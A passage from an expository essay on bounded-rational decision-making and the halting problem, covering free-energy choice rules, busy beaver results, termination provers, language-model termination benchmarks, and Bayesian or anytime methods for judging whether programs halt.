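C(A|B) = −(1/α) · ln Pr(A|B) = (1/α) · ln(expected draws),

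where α is a positive constant that sets the unit.

They then treat deliberation as a search of this kind. Before deliberation, a large set of points is divided among the actions in proportion to the prior p. Deliberation picks out a smaller set, divided in proportion to the new probabilities P. The difficulty of hitting the smaller set is

Σ P(a) · C_a + (1/α) · Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/p(a)),

where C_a is the difficulty of hitting it when the agent already knows that the action will be a. The second term is the relative entropy, and it appears because the agent does not know in advance which action it will end up with. Ortega and colleagues define the utility U(a) of an action as a constant minus C_a. Making the search as easy as possible then means maximizing the "free energy", a name borrowed from physics:

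F = Σ P(a) · U(a) − (1/α) · Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/p(a)).

F is the expected utility minus a penalty for information, and the exponential rule maximizes it. If P* denotes the rule's probabilities, then F for any probabilities P equals (1/α) · (ln Z − D(P‖P*)), where D(P‖P*) is the relative entropy of P with respect to P*, in nats. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when P = P*, so only P* attains the maximum, which is (1/α) · ln Z.

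Ortega and colleagues call this maximum the certainty-equivalent, the guaranteed utility that the agent would value as much as the whole decision. In the example with 1,000 actions, an agent with α = 5 gets an expected utility of 0.1293. Subtracting 0.1018 for information leaves a certainty-equivalent of 0.0275.

This result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. Defining utility as ease of search fits rejection sampling, where actions with higher utility are accepted more often, but an agent's utilities normally depend on what it wants, not on how it searches. The condition on successive steps singles out relative entropy as the penalty. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) derives the same penalty by assuming that a decision uses the same total resources whether it is made in one step or several.

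The derivation also avoids the regress in deciding how long to deliberate, because the agent that Ortega and colleagues describe does not reason about the resources its reasoning uses. It searches until something interrupts it, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and information. Somebody must still set α, or at least decide what happens if the agent is interrupted before it has accepted anything.

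### Deferring to a successor

An agent may be able to hand the decision to a successor with a higher α. The successor could be a faster machine or the same agent after an upgrade. In the example with 1,000 actions, an agent with α = 5 gets 0.129 on average and a successor with α = 10 gets 0.957. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to deferring and spreads the rest evenly over the 1,000 actions. Deferring has weight 1/2 · exp(5 × 0.957), or about 60, and the other actions have a total weight of about 0.57. The agent therefore defers 99% of the time.

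If the penalty for deferring is 0.9, deferring is worth only 0.057, yet the agent still defers 54% of the time, even though it would get 0.129 by choosing for itself. It does so because the rule effectively compares 0.057 with 0.0275, the certainty-equivalent of choosing alone after subtracting the penalty for the agent's own deliberation.

The decision trees of Ortega and colleagues, in which every choice can have its own α, also penalize the successor's deliberation. Handing over to the successor is then worth its certainty-equivalent, 0.314 instead of 0.957. With no other penalty for deferring, the agent now defers 81% of the time. Which figure is right depends on whether the successor's search should count against the agent.

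To calculate either figure, the agent needs to know how well the successor will do. If it finds out by simulating the successor, it makes the successor's 957 draws itself and saves nothing. When the agent and successor have the same α, the two nested choices reduce to a single exponential choice over all the final actions, which shortens the formula without reducing the search. Jessicat wanted a substitute for the simulation that took less computation, like the 50% estimate for a logical puzzle that is too hard to solve, but had not yet worked one out. A record of the successor's past results might be enough, because the agent doesn't need the reasoning behind them.

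An agent can also defer forever. Suppose that each day it can press a button or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. Pressing the button on day t is worth 1 − 2^(−t), so pressing later is always slightly better, but never pressing it is worth 0. If the agent always takes the best action and expects tomorrow's version to press the button, it will wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button and gets 0.

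Random choice prevents this. The expected utilities of pressing and waiting differ by at most 1, so with equal priors the agent presses with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^α) each day. For α = 5 this is about 0.67%. The chance that nobody has pressed the button after 1,000 days is then at most 0.12%, and it approaches zero as the days go on. Jessicat also noted that the agent knows its successors may fail to press. This makes waiting less attractive, so at some point pressing becomes worthwhile, depending on how much the agent values pressing later.

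The argument works only if α stays below some limit. If each successor has a higher α than the last, the guaranteed daily chances can shrink so fast that they no longer ensure that anyone presses the button. The same randomness is also dangerous, because an agent with a fixed α that faces a button it should never press will eventually press it.

### Bits and computing steps

The free energy penalizes information, but a real machine uses time and memory, and it can use a lot of both to gain little information. At α = 5, the agent with 1,000 actions gains 0.73 bits and makes 129 draws on average. Penalizing draws instead of bits also changes which α is best. In this example the expected utility is exactly N/1000, where N is the expected number of draws, so subtracting c for each draw leaves N · (1/1000 − c). The agent should therefore make α as high as possible when c is below 0.001, and take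 the first action it draws when c is above 0.001.

Counting bits of information also doesn't distinguish good search methods from bad ones. Finding one item among 1,024 takes 10 bits. Drawing blindly takes 1,024 draws on average. If the items come in 32 groups of 32 and the agent can recognize the right group, it needs about 32 draws to find the group and 32 more to find the item, or 64 draws for the same 10 bits. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) makes the same point with a sorted list, where halving the list at every step is much faster than checking the items in order.

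The mismatch is largest when evaluating a single action is hard. A chess player with 30 legal moves and no initial preference gains at most 5 bits by choosing one, yet searching the whole game tree would take far too long. A bet on whether a program halts has only two answers, so it involves at most 1 bit, but no program can answer correctly in every case. Rejection sampling does not help here, because Ortega and colleagues assume that the agent can evaluate each option in a constant number of steps. The mismatch can also go the other way. Copying a 1,000-bit password from a note takes about 1,000 steps, while an agent that started from a uniform prior and drew passwords at random would need about 2^1000 draws to find it.

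Ortega and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the exact relationship between information constraints and the usual measures of time and space "is not known", and they leave the extension to programs for future work. The free energy does have the advantage of needing no assumptions about a particular domain, whereas bounded optimality ranks the programs of a particular machine. But they assume that all the limits on an agent's deliberation can be condensed into α, and the examples above give reasons to doubt this.

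Two earlier arguments were meant to tie information processing more closely to the real resources it uses. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) consider a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume fixes −log₂ p bits and takes work proportional to that number. They extend the formula to a coin, a door and a train, each with its own conversion factor, larger than the molecule's. The formula relates bits to energy, but it does not give the number of steps a computation needs to find which state the device should be in.

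Their other argument treats α as a number of samples. Suppose an agent draws m numbers from an urn and keeps the largest. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it does best to stop after about 35 draws. They prove that the exponential rule and the best of α draws give nearly the same probabilities once α is large enough. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012), also by Ortega and Braun, concludes that such parameters "correspond directly to computational effort". But the two methods agree for large α because both almost always select the best action. In the example with 1,000 actions, the exponential rule with α = 10 selects it 96% of the time, compared with 1% for the best of ten draws.

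Gottwald and Braun claim, more modestly, that the resources needed to reduce uncertainty by a given amount depend on the process used, and that the measure based on relative entropy may serve as a baseline when nothing is known about that process. They also find evidence that this measure describes a minimum that no way of splitting up the decision can reduce. This is easier to defend than a direct match with computing time, and it fits the bound D ≤ log₂ N for rejection sampling.

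Other researchers have changed the measure of distance. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out that relative entropy is infinite for any plan that uses an action with zero prior probability, even if the plan seems close to the prior. It proposes Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how similar the actions are. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) works out the same kind of trade-off with the Pearson χ² divergence and the squared Hellinger divergence. Each measure leads to a different choice rule, and deciding between them would require a comparison with actual computing times.

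In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) assume a link between relative entropy and reaction time but do not test it. Their simulated agent learns to cross a grid with holes or a cliff, and is penalized when its choice in a given square departs from its usual mix of moves. They set its reaction time to a fixed baseline plus the relative entropy times a constant, and choose both the baseline and the constant arbitrarily. The predicted times are longest where mistakes have serious consequences, such as beside the cliff.

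The evidence cited for a connection comes from Hick's experiments on human reaction times, in which the average response time rose roughly in a straight line with the number of bits needed to determine the response. That supports modelling people's simple choices with a penalty for each bit, but it is evidence against the idea that people make those choices by rejection sampling, one draw at a time. Doubling the number of equally likely responses adds one bit, which added a roughly fixed amount of time in Hick's experiments. An agent that used rejection sampling and nearly always found the right response would need about twice as many draws.

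## Programs that never stop, though no proof shows it

An agent that cannot store the answer to every halting question could try to prove the answers one at a time, but some true answers will have no proof in the theory it uses. Let T be a sound formal theory, meaning one that proves only true claims, and suppose a program can list T's axioms. A program can then list T's theorems too. If T proved every true claim of the form "p never halts", an agent could solve the halting problem by running p while searching for that theorem, which is impossible. So T cannot prove some true claims of this form.

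bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a concrete example of the argument. Let M be a program that prints the theorems of T and halts if it finds the theorem "M never halts". M can refer to itself because a program can contain a coded copy of its own text. If M halted, T would have proved a falsehood. So M never halts, and since M eventually reaches every theorem, T has no proof that M never halts.

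Anyone who assumes that T is sound can conclude that the program never halts, though T cannot prove this. A stronger theory can include that assumption as an axiom, but the same construction then gives another program that never halts, which the stronger theory cannot prove.

A program that halts can always be proved to halt, because the record of its run is a proof, which any theory with elementary arithmetic can reproduce. So if such a theory can neither prove nor refute that a program halts, the program runs forever. For example, a proof that set theory cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture would also show that the conjecture is true.

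### Proved, unproved and unprovable

A program that starts at 1 and keeps adding 2 until it reaches an even number will never halt. The proof takes one line, because adding 2 to an odd number always gives another odd number.

The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture also never halts if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved that it is. Somebody may yet find a proof, or the standard axioms may be too weak for one. "Not yet proved" describes what people know at a given time and leaves open whether a proof exists.

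A third program searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a list of axioms strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. The program prints ZF's theorems and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If ZF is consistent, the program never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, so "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular theory.

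### The busy beaver function

Researchers measure how small a hard program can be by counting the states of a Turing machine. The machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step it reads one cell and looks up the table entry for that symbol and its current state. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the entry is blank, the machine halts.

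In the busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when it starts on a tape of zeros. An agent that knew S(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts from that start by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. No algorithm can decide this for every n, so S is not computable. No computable function f stays above S either, because running each machine for f(n) steps would work just as well.

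Some individual values of S can still be found. By 1983 mathematicians had found S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had published the proof for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that it is, so S(5) = 47,176,870.

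There are 21¹⁰ ways to fill in a five-state table, or about 16.7 trillion, but most of the differences between them do not matter. For example, if a machine's first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in the same state", the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine entries. About 794 billion tables begin with that entry. The proof therefore starts with a blank table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and then branches into every way of filling that entry, treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

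The halting machines were easy, since none runs for more than 47 million steps. For the others, contributors to bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022, wrote "deciders", programs that each recognize some family of non-halting machines. Some deciders look for loops. Most of the rest use the idea behind the odd-number proof above. They find a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. The set can be much larger than what the machine visits, so the decider does not have to predict the run exactly. One such method, which Georgi Georgiev used in a 2003 program and bbchallenge later improved, handled slightly more than 99.87% of the machines, not counting those that loop.

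Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no direct run could have revealed the loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, now called Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. Coq lists the machines itself and runs deciders that it has verified. A reader who trusts Coq has to check only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. By contrast, Brady finished his four-state proof by examining the printed histories of the remaining machines until he was satisfied that they would never stop. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude that month to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean, another proof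 checker, and by 25 July the translation also covered the last two machines.

### Six states

A full list of six-state machines, reduced in the same way, has about 33 billion entries. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 unsolved machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. The number had been 964 in early September. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

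Some of the remaining machines look very hard to decide. The best known is Antihydra, which follows a simple rule described in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*. It starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, it adds 2 to the counter, and if the number is odd, it subtracts 1. It then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounds down, and repeats. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The first six numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, and the counter after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9.

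If even and odd numbers came up like fair coin flips, the counter would almost certainly never reach −1. Let q be the chance that it ever falls one level below its present value. Half the time it falls at once, and otherwise it rises by 2 and has to fall three levels, so

q = 1/2 + q³/2.

The solution below 1 is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From a height h, the chance of ever reaching −1 is q^(h+1). Simulations have run the rule for 2³⁸ steps, after which the counter exceeds 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. The chance of halting from there is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

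This is not a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and nobody has shown that they behave like coin flips. A similar question about repeated multiplication by 3/2, Mahler's Z-number problem, has been open for decades. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad probabilistic model can imply that a machine is certain to halt when a proof shows that it never does. Still, an agent would be foolish to pay much for a ticket that pays out if Antihydra halts.

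Other six-state machines are expected to halt, but after too many steps for anyone to observe it by running them. One machine has an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever and a 2/5 chance of halting. The longest known halting run takes more steps than a tower of powers, 10^10^10^…, with eleven million tens. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know that Brady's similar prediction about S(5) was wrong.

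### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Nobody knows whether ZF can prove that Antihydra never halts. If ZF is consistent, a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. Programmers have competed to build small machines of this kind. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published one with 7,910 states in May 2016. It tests a combinatorial statement whose independence from set theory depends on a result for which Harvey Friedman has not published a proof. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. Stefan O'Rear built one with 748 states in the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025.

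The record then fell four times in eleven days. The smallest machine listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* has 215 states, and Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October 2026. It comes with a Rocq proof written with Claude. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts. ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice to ZF, can prove exactly the same machines non-halting.

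ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(215). If it could, it could also prove that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps, and so that the machine never halts. The five-state proof uses only methods available in ZF, so the first value that ZF cannot prove is one of S(6) through S(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20).

These machines are tiny programs. An n-state machine has 2n table entries with 4n + 1 possibilities each, so its table contains 2n · log₂(4n + 1) bits.

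| States | Size of the table | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 bytes | Every machine is settled |
| 6 | 7 bytes | Includes Antihydra, which is unproved |
| 15 | 22 bytes | Enough to encode a hard conjecture by Paul Erdős |
| 25 | 42 bytes | Enough for a search that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 120 | 267 bytes | Enough, according to a September 2026 preprint, for a machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false |
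| 215 | 524 bytes | Enough for a machine that ZF cannot settle, if ZF is consistent |

Most programs of these sizes are easy. But an agent cannot avoid the hard cases just by refusing to consider long programs.

### What termination provers do

Software engineers ask whether programs halt because an endless loop can freeze a system. A termination prover looks for particular kinds of proof. Take a program that receives a whole number x and subtracts 2 until x equals 0. If x is positive and even, it falls at each step until it reaches 0, so the program halts. A quantity that must keep falling but cannot fall forever is called a ranking function. If x is odd, it stays odd and never reaches 0. The odd numbers form a recurrent set, a set of states that the program never leaves and in which it never halts. The prover should report that the program can run forever, because some inputs make it do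 so.

Real programs have many variables and branches, and tools search them in different ways. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) describes the leading entrants in the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. UAutomizer represents the program's possible paths as a graph and uses a logic solver to discard paths that no real run can take. PROTON looks for a loop state that recurs, which proves that the program can run forever. If it finds none, it falls back on "high-confidence termination checks" from another tool.

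A prover gives up when none of its methods produces a proof or when it runs out of resources. The competition allows 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each program, and a tool can answer "unknown". That answer gives little information about the program, because there may be a short proof of a kind the tool does not look for. Other programs are hard for any prover. A prover would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture or find a counterexample to decide whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts.

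### Language models as predictors

Sultan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict termination without a special tool. They used the 2,328 C programs in the competition's termination category, about two-thirds of which always halt. In the scoring, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point with a valid proof and 0 without one, and "unknown" earns 0. Wrongly reporting non-termination loses 16 points, and wrongly reporting termination loses 32.

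Under these rules, an entrant that gives termination a probability p gains on average by answering "terminates" only if 2p > 32(1 − p), so p must be above 16/17, or about 94%. Below that, "unknown" is better. The researchers got the models to abstain by sampling ten answers for each program and accepting a verdict only if all the definite answers agreed. GPT-5 then scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind PROTON but ahead of the other tools. Abstaining helped the weaker models most. GPT-4o's score rose from −5,145 with single answers to 546 with this method.

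The models were much worse at proving non-termination. A model had to describe an endless run as a graph with a cycle of program states, and UAutomizer then checked the graph. GPT-5 supplied a valid graph for only 41% of the programs it correctly called non-terminating, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its graphs failed because of their content. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

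The required format may cause part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph on the first attempt 80% of the time. When Sultan and colleagues instead asked it for the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "x is odd or negative" in the subtraction example, it was right 87% of the time. On 40 programs with products and squares, its accuracy in giving the condition fell to 77%.

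The comparison with the tools is rough. The models did not compete officially, they used different and generally more expensive computing, and only one checker judged their proofs. The competition's programs also have known answers, so high scores on them are little evidence of how the models would do on programs like Antihydra. Newer models may do better at proofs. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 a bbchallenge contributor claimed to have used GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle to solve 21 of the 60 remaining two-state, five-symbol machines.

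### Why an agent cannot keep to provable cases

An agent might bet only on programs that its theory T can prove either halt or never halt. If it writes the programs itself, it can apply a similar restriction, such as allowing only loops with a limit fixed in advance. This excludes some useful programs, but the agent knows that the rest halt.

The policy fails for arbitrary programs because the agent has no general way to tell which ones T can settle. Suppose it had such a test, and that T is sound and proves every true halting claim. If T could settle a program, the agent would eventually find the proof by searching. If T could not, the agent could answer "never halts", because T can settle every program that halts. The agent would then have solved the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

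The agent can still search for a proof for a fixed time, but failing to find one doesn't tell it whether the program will halt soon, halt after an enormous number of steps, or never halt. Declining the bet doesn't avoid the problem either, because the agent then takes the $5 instead of the $10 ticket, which is worse if the program is more likely than not to halt.

### Finite memory

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, argues that the problem comes from assuming infinite memory. He cites an estimate from physics that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits, and proposes modeling agents and environments with only finite sets. The halting problem is then decidable. A deterministic program with b bits of memory, including those that track its current instruction, has at most 2^b configurations. If it runs for more than 2^b steps, it has repeated a configuration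 and will never halt.

Hibbard extends the point to logic. Over a finite set, a "for every" statement is equivalent to a list of claims joined by "and", so a theory of such sets can be consistent, complete and decidable. An agent that reasons only about a finite environment would not need arithmetic over all the whole numbers, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to its reasoning.

The argument is correct, but a finite model can change whether a program halts. The subtraction program above, started at −2, would run forever with unlimited numbers, but it halts after about two billion steps on a computer whose 32-bit numbers wrap around. Conversely, the record six-state machine halts on an endless tape but would run out of memory in Hibbard's universe, because a halting run never repeats a configuration and this run is far longer than 2^(10¹²⁰) steps. A Goldbach search with finite memory tests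 the conjecture only up to some limit.

The number of steps is a bigger difficulty. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² configurations, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, running through them all would take about 10²⁴⁴⁸ seconds. Many programs halt or repeat a configuration much sooner, but an agent can't assume that an arbitrary program will. The agent also needs roughly as much memory as the program it judges, or the diagonal argument would apply again. No agent inside the universe could therefore use this method on the whole universe.

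Hibbard acknowledges much of this. He says the resources needed to find the best model of the environment grow exponentially with the length of the agent's history, so a real agent has to approximate. He considers inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed more serious problems for agents than undecidability.

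## Inferring non-halting from a long wait

An agent that finds no proof either way can still run the program and watch. The longer it runs without a result, the more likely it is that no result will ever come, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Let w be the agent's no-answer probability before the run starts, and let S(t) be the probability that a program which does halt is still running after t steps. A program that never halts is certain to be running then. If there is no result by step t, the no-answer probability therefore rises to

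w(t) = w / (w + (1 − w) · S(t)).

Suppose w = 0.2 and the agent thinks that only 1% of halting programs run longer than it has waited. Then w(t) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.96. The ticket that pays $10 if the program halts was worth $8 at the start and is now worth about 38 cents.

How quickly the no-answer probability rises then depends on S. Two agents might both start at w = 0.2, the first with S(t) = 1/√t and the second with S(t) = 1/(1 + log₁₀ t). After a million steps without a result, the no-answer probability is 99.6% for the first agent and 64% for the second. After a trillion steps, it is still only 76% for the second.

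Any S must approach zero, because a halting program halts at some finite step. So an agent whose w is above zero can become as sure of non-halting as it likes by waiting long enough. D'Abramo, in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, also takes a Bayesian approach and shows that, under some general conditions, one can define a maximum running time after which the chance of halting is below any chosen value. But an agent can use this time only if it can compute it, and a well-defined time may not be computable.

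### Eight programs

The update is easy to follow when every running time is known. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, begins with a machine that has only eight programs, each three bits long. Two halt at step 1, one each halts at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. If an agent runs one of the eight at random, the probability it assigns to the program never halting changes as follows.

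| Steps without halting | Programs still running | Of these, halt later | No-answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The formula gives the same figures. After five steps, four of the six halting programs are still running, so S = 2/3 and w(5) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3), which is 1/3. The agent learns nothing by waiting from step 2 to step 7, because no program halts in that interval.

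For a universal machine, the same table exists for every program length N. A program that could fill in the table for every N would solve the halting problem, so Calude and Stay look for a computable substitute.

### A postulated distribution of running times

Calude and Stay draw a time at random as well as a program. There is no uniform distribution over all the whole numbers, so they assume a computable distribution ρ in which the probability of long times falls off at a known rate. For any k, a program can then compute a time such that all later times together have probability below 2^(−k). They conclude that one can compute a bound T such that an N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2^(−k) of ever halting.

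For the eight programs, this probability is the chance that a randomly drawn program halts exactly at a randomly drawn step. If the step is one of the first 17, there are 136 equally likely pairs of program and step. The program halts at the drawn step in six of them, so the chance is 4.4%, although 75% of the programs halt. Drawing from the first 1,000 steps instead lowers the chance to 0.075% for the same programs. The probability is small because each program halts at no more than one step, and it would be almost as small if all eight programs halted.

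Their worked example of a distribution has the same weakness. They number all programs and give program i the weight 2^(−i)/t_i, where t_i is its running time, or zero weight if it never halts. The sum of these weights, which they call Υ, is computable even though halting is not, because a program that runs for a very long time contributes almost nothing whether it halts or not. They then divide each weight by Υ and use the result for program i as the probability of *time* i. With this distribution, the bound on the waiting time is

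T > k − ⌊log₂ Υ⌋.

If Υ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, an agent that wants an error below one in a million (k = 20) has to wait 23 steps. The bound does not depend on program length. A program that counts to 1,000 and then stops is still running after 23 steps, and such programs are common. An agent that used the theorem to bet on whether programs halt would therefore lose, although the theorem is correct as a statement about ρ.

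They also prove that the set of halting programs splits into a computable part and a remainder with probability below 2^(−k). The computable part contains the programs that halt before a computed bound, so one can identify them by running each program up to that bound. The remainder has low probability only because ρ gives late times low probability.

Calude and Stay say that the choice of distribution "is paramount". They defend the postulate partly by pointing out that long times are rare under every computable distribution, so the choice makes little difference in the limit. This does not help an agent that has waited a particular length of time. The two agents above also agree in the limit, but they still differ by 36 percentage points after a million steps.

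### The steps at which a program can stop

Their other defence, which does not depend on ρ, uses algorithmic information to show that a program that runs for a long time can stop only at certain steps.

1. Take an N-bit program p that halts. A slightly longer program can run p, count the steps and print the count. Calude and Stay put the extra length c at no more than 2 bits for a machine with a built-in counting instruction.
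2. The number of the step at which p halts therefore has a description of about N + c bits.
3. Call a time algorithmically random if its shortest description is almost as long as the time written in binary, meaning at least m − log₂ m bits for a time with m binary digits, not counting the leading 1. At least a fraction 1 − 1/m of the times of that length are random in this sense.
4. A time of 2^(2N+2c+1) or later has at least 2N + 2c + 1 such digits. If it is random, its shortest description is too long for it to be p's halting time.

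An N-bit program that is still running at step 2^(2N+2c+1) cannot stop at any algorithmically random time. For a 100-bit program with c = 2, the threshold is 2²⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶¹ steps. A random time of that size takes at least 197 bits to describe, but any time at which the program halted could be described in about 102 bits, using the program and a step counter.

Since most times are random, the times at which the program could still halt are rare. Calude and Stay prove that their density (their share of all steps up to T) approaches zero at a computable rate as T grows.

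Plain counting gives the same conclusion more quickly. There are 2^N programs of N bits, and each halts at most once, so they halt at no more than 2^N of the first T steps, a fraction of at most 2^N/T. For 100-bit programs and T = 2²⁰⁵, that is 2^(−105), or about 2.5 × 10^(−32). The argument from algorithmic information also describes the steps at which programs can still halt. They are numbers with short descriptions for their size, such as 2^1000, or the step at which a search reaches the first counterexample to some conjecture.

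### From random times to one program

A low density of halting steps means that a program is unlikely to stop at exactly a step chosen at random. But the agent's ticket pays if the program stops at any later step. There are infinitely many later steps, so each can be an unlikely place to stop even if the program is certain to stop at one of them. For example, a program written to halt at step 2^1000 will halt, even though steps of that kind are very rare.

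The gap is clear on a modified machine that does nothing for 2^(2^N) steps before running an N-bit program normally. The machine is still universal, and the theorem about random times still holds for it. But every halting program, apart from some very short ones, now halts after the threshold. An agent that has waited until the threshold has S = 1, and its no-answer probability is still w.

Calude and Stay describe a similar trick, a simulator that takes an enormous number of steps to carry out each program. They also describe the opposite trick, which starts with a program that never halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and defines a new universal machine that runs this program when given the single bit 1. The test of the hypothesis is now one bit long, and its threshold is absurdly early. They recommend using an "honest" machine, which counts neither too much nor too little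 time for each step. This is sensible, but they do not define honesty, and without a definition an agent cannot get its degree of belief from the theorem.

Calude and Stay also concede that the size of the threshold is a problem. On a natural universal machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long. With c = 2, its threshold is 2⁶⁹⁷³, or about 10²⁰⁹⁹ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, reaching it would take about 10²⁰⁸¹ seconds. The program for the Riemann hypothesis has 7,780 bits, which more than doubles the exponent. Calude and Stay call such runs hopeless for most interesting conjectures, whose programs are longer than 100 bits. The threshold is still too large with a tighter encoding. For the 42-byte Goldbach machine with 25 states, the same formula with the same c gives about 10²⁰⁴ steps.

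### Anytime algorithms

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at a feasible time and get an answer with some measure of its quality. *Renormalization and Computation II* (Manin, 2009) turned Calude and Stay's result into a rule of this kind. The rule is to number the programs, run program x for about c·x² steps, where c is now a different constant, and declare that it will never halt if it has not halted by then. N-bit programs have numbers between 2^N and 2^(N+1), so x² steps is roughly the earlier threshold of 2^(2N).

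Manin also showed that the argument applies to any function a program computes, including the memory another program uses as well as its running time. Let f be such a function, which may have no value for some inputs. For every large enough x, f(x) either has no value, is below a bound such as (x + 1)^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero, or is not algorithmically random. As before, this is because x and the program for f together describe f(x), so a value much larger than x must be compressible. This general form also shows how little can be concluded about halting from the theorem, since "no value" is only one of the possibilities and has no probability attached to it.

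Replacing the exponent 2 with one just above 1 lowers the Goldbach threshold to a little over 10¹⁰⁴⁹ steps. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) proves the compressibility result in a more general setting, follows Manin in converting it into an anytime algorithm, and shows that the cut-off "cannot be significantly improved".

A feasible method must therefore get its cut-off some other way. *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu, 2018) uses computable probability distributions based on running times. Its algorithm runs a program up to a cut-off, declares it non-halting if it is still running, and estimates the probability that this is an error. This is a practical form of the Bayesian update, and the error estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution. The sequel, Calude and Dumitrescu's *A statistical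 anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, develops a statistical version.

Statistics on running times are limited by how long the programs were run. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 random programs for a billion steps each and records when they halt. The record shows how many halted between a million and a billion steps, but the agent can't use it to distinguish a program that halts later from one that never halts. The agent can fit a curve to the record and extend it, but the extension is again an assumption about S. There is a partial mathematical answer to how badly such an assumption can fail.

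### No computable wait is long enough

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, count programs without assuming a distribution of running times. They fix an *optimal* machine, on which the shortest program for any string is at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. This rules out languages that pad their programs with junk. Let H_n be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt on this machine.

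The shortest description of H_n, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt, is n bits long, give or take a constant. Anyone who knows n and H_n can run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until H_n of them have halted. The rest never will, so the outputs include every string that has a program of at most n bits, and the first string missing from them has complexity above n. If H_n had a description much shorter than n bits, this string would too, which is impossible.

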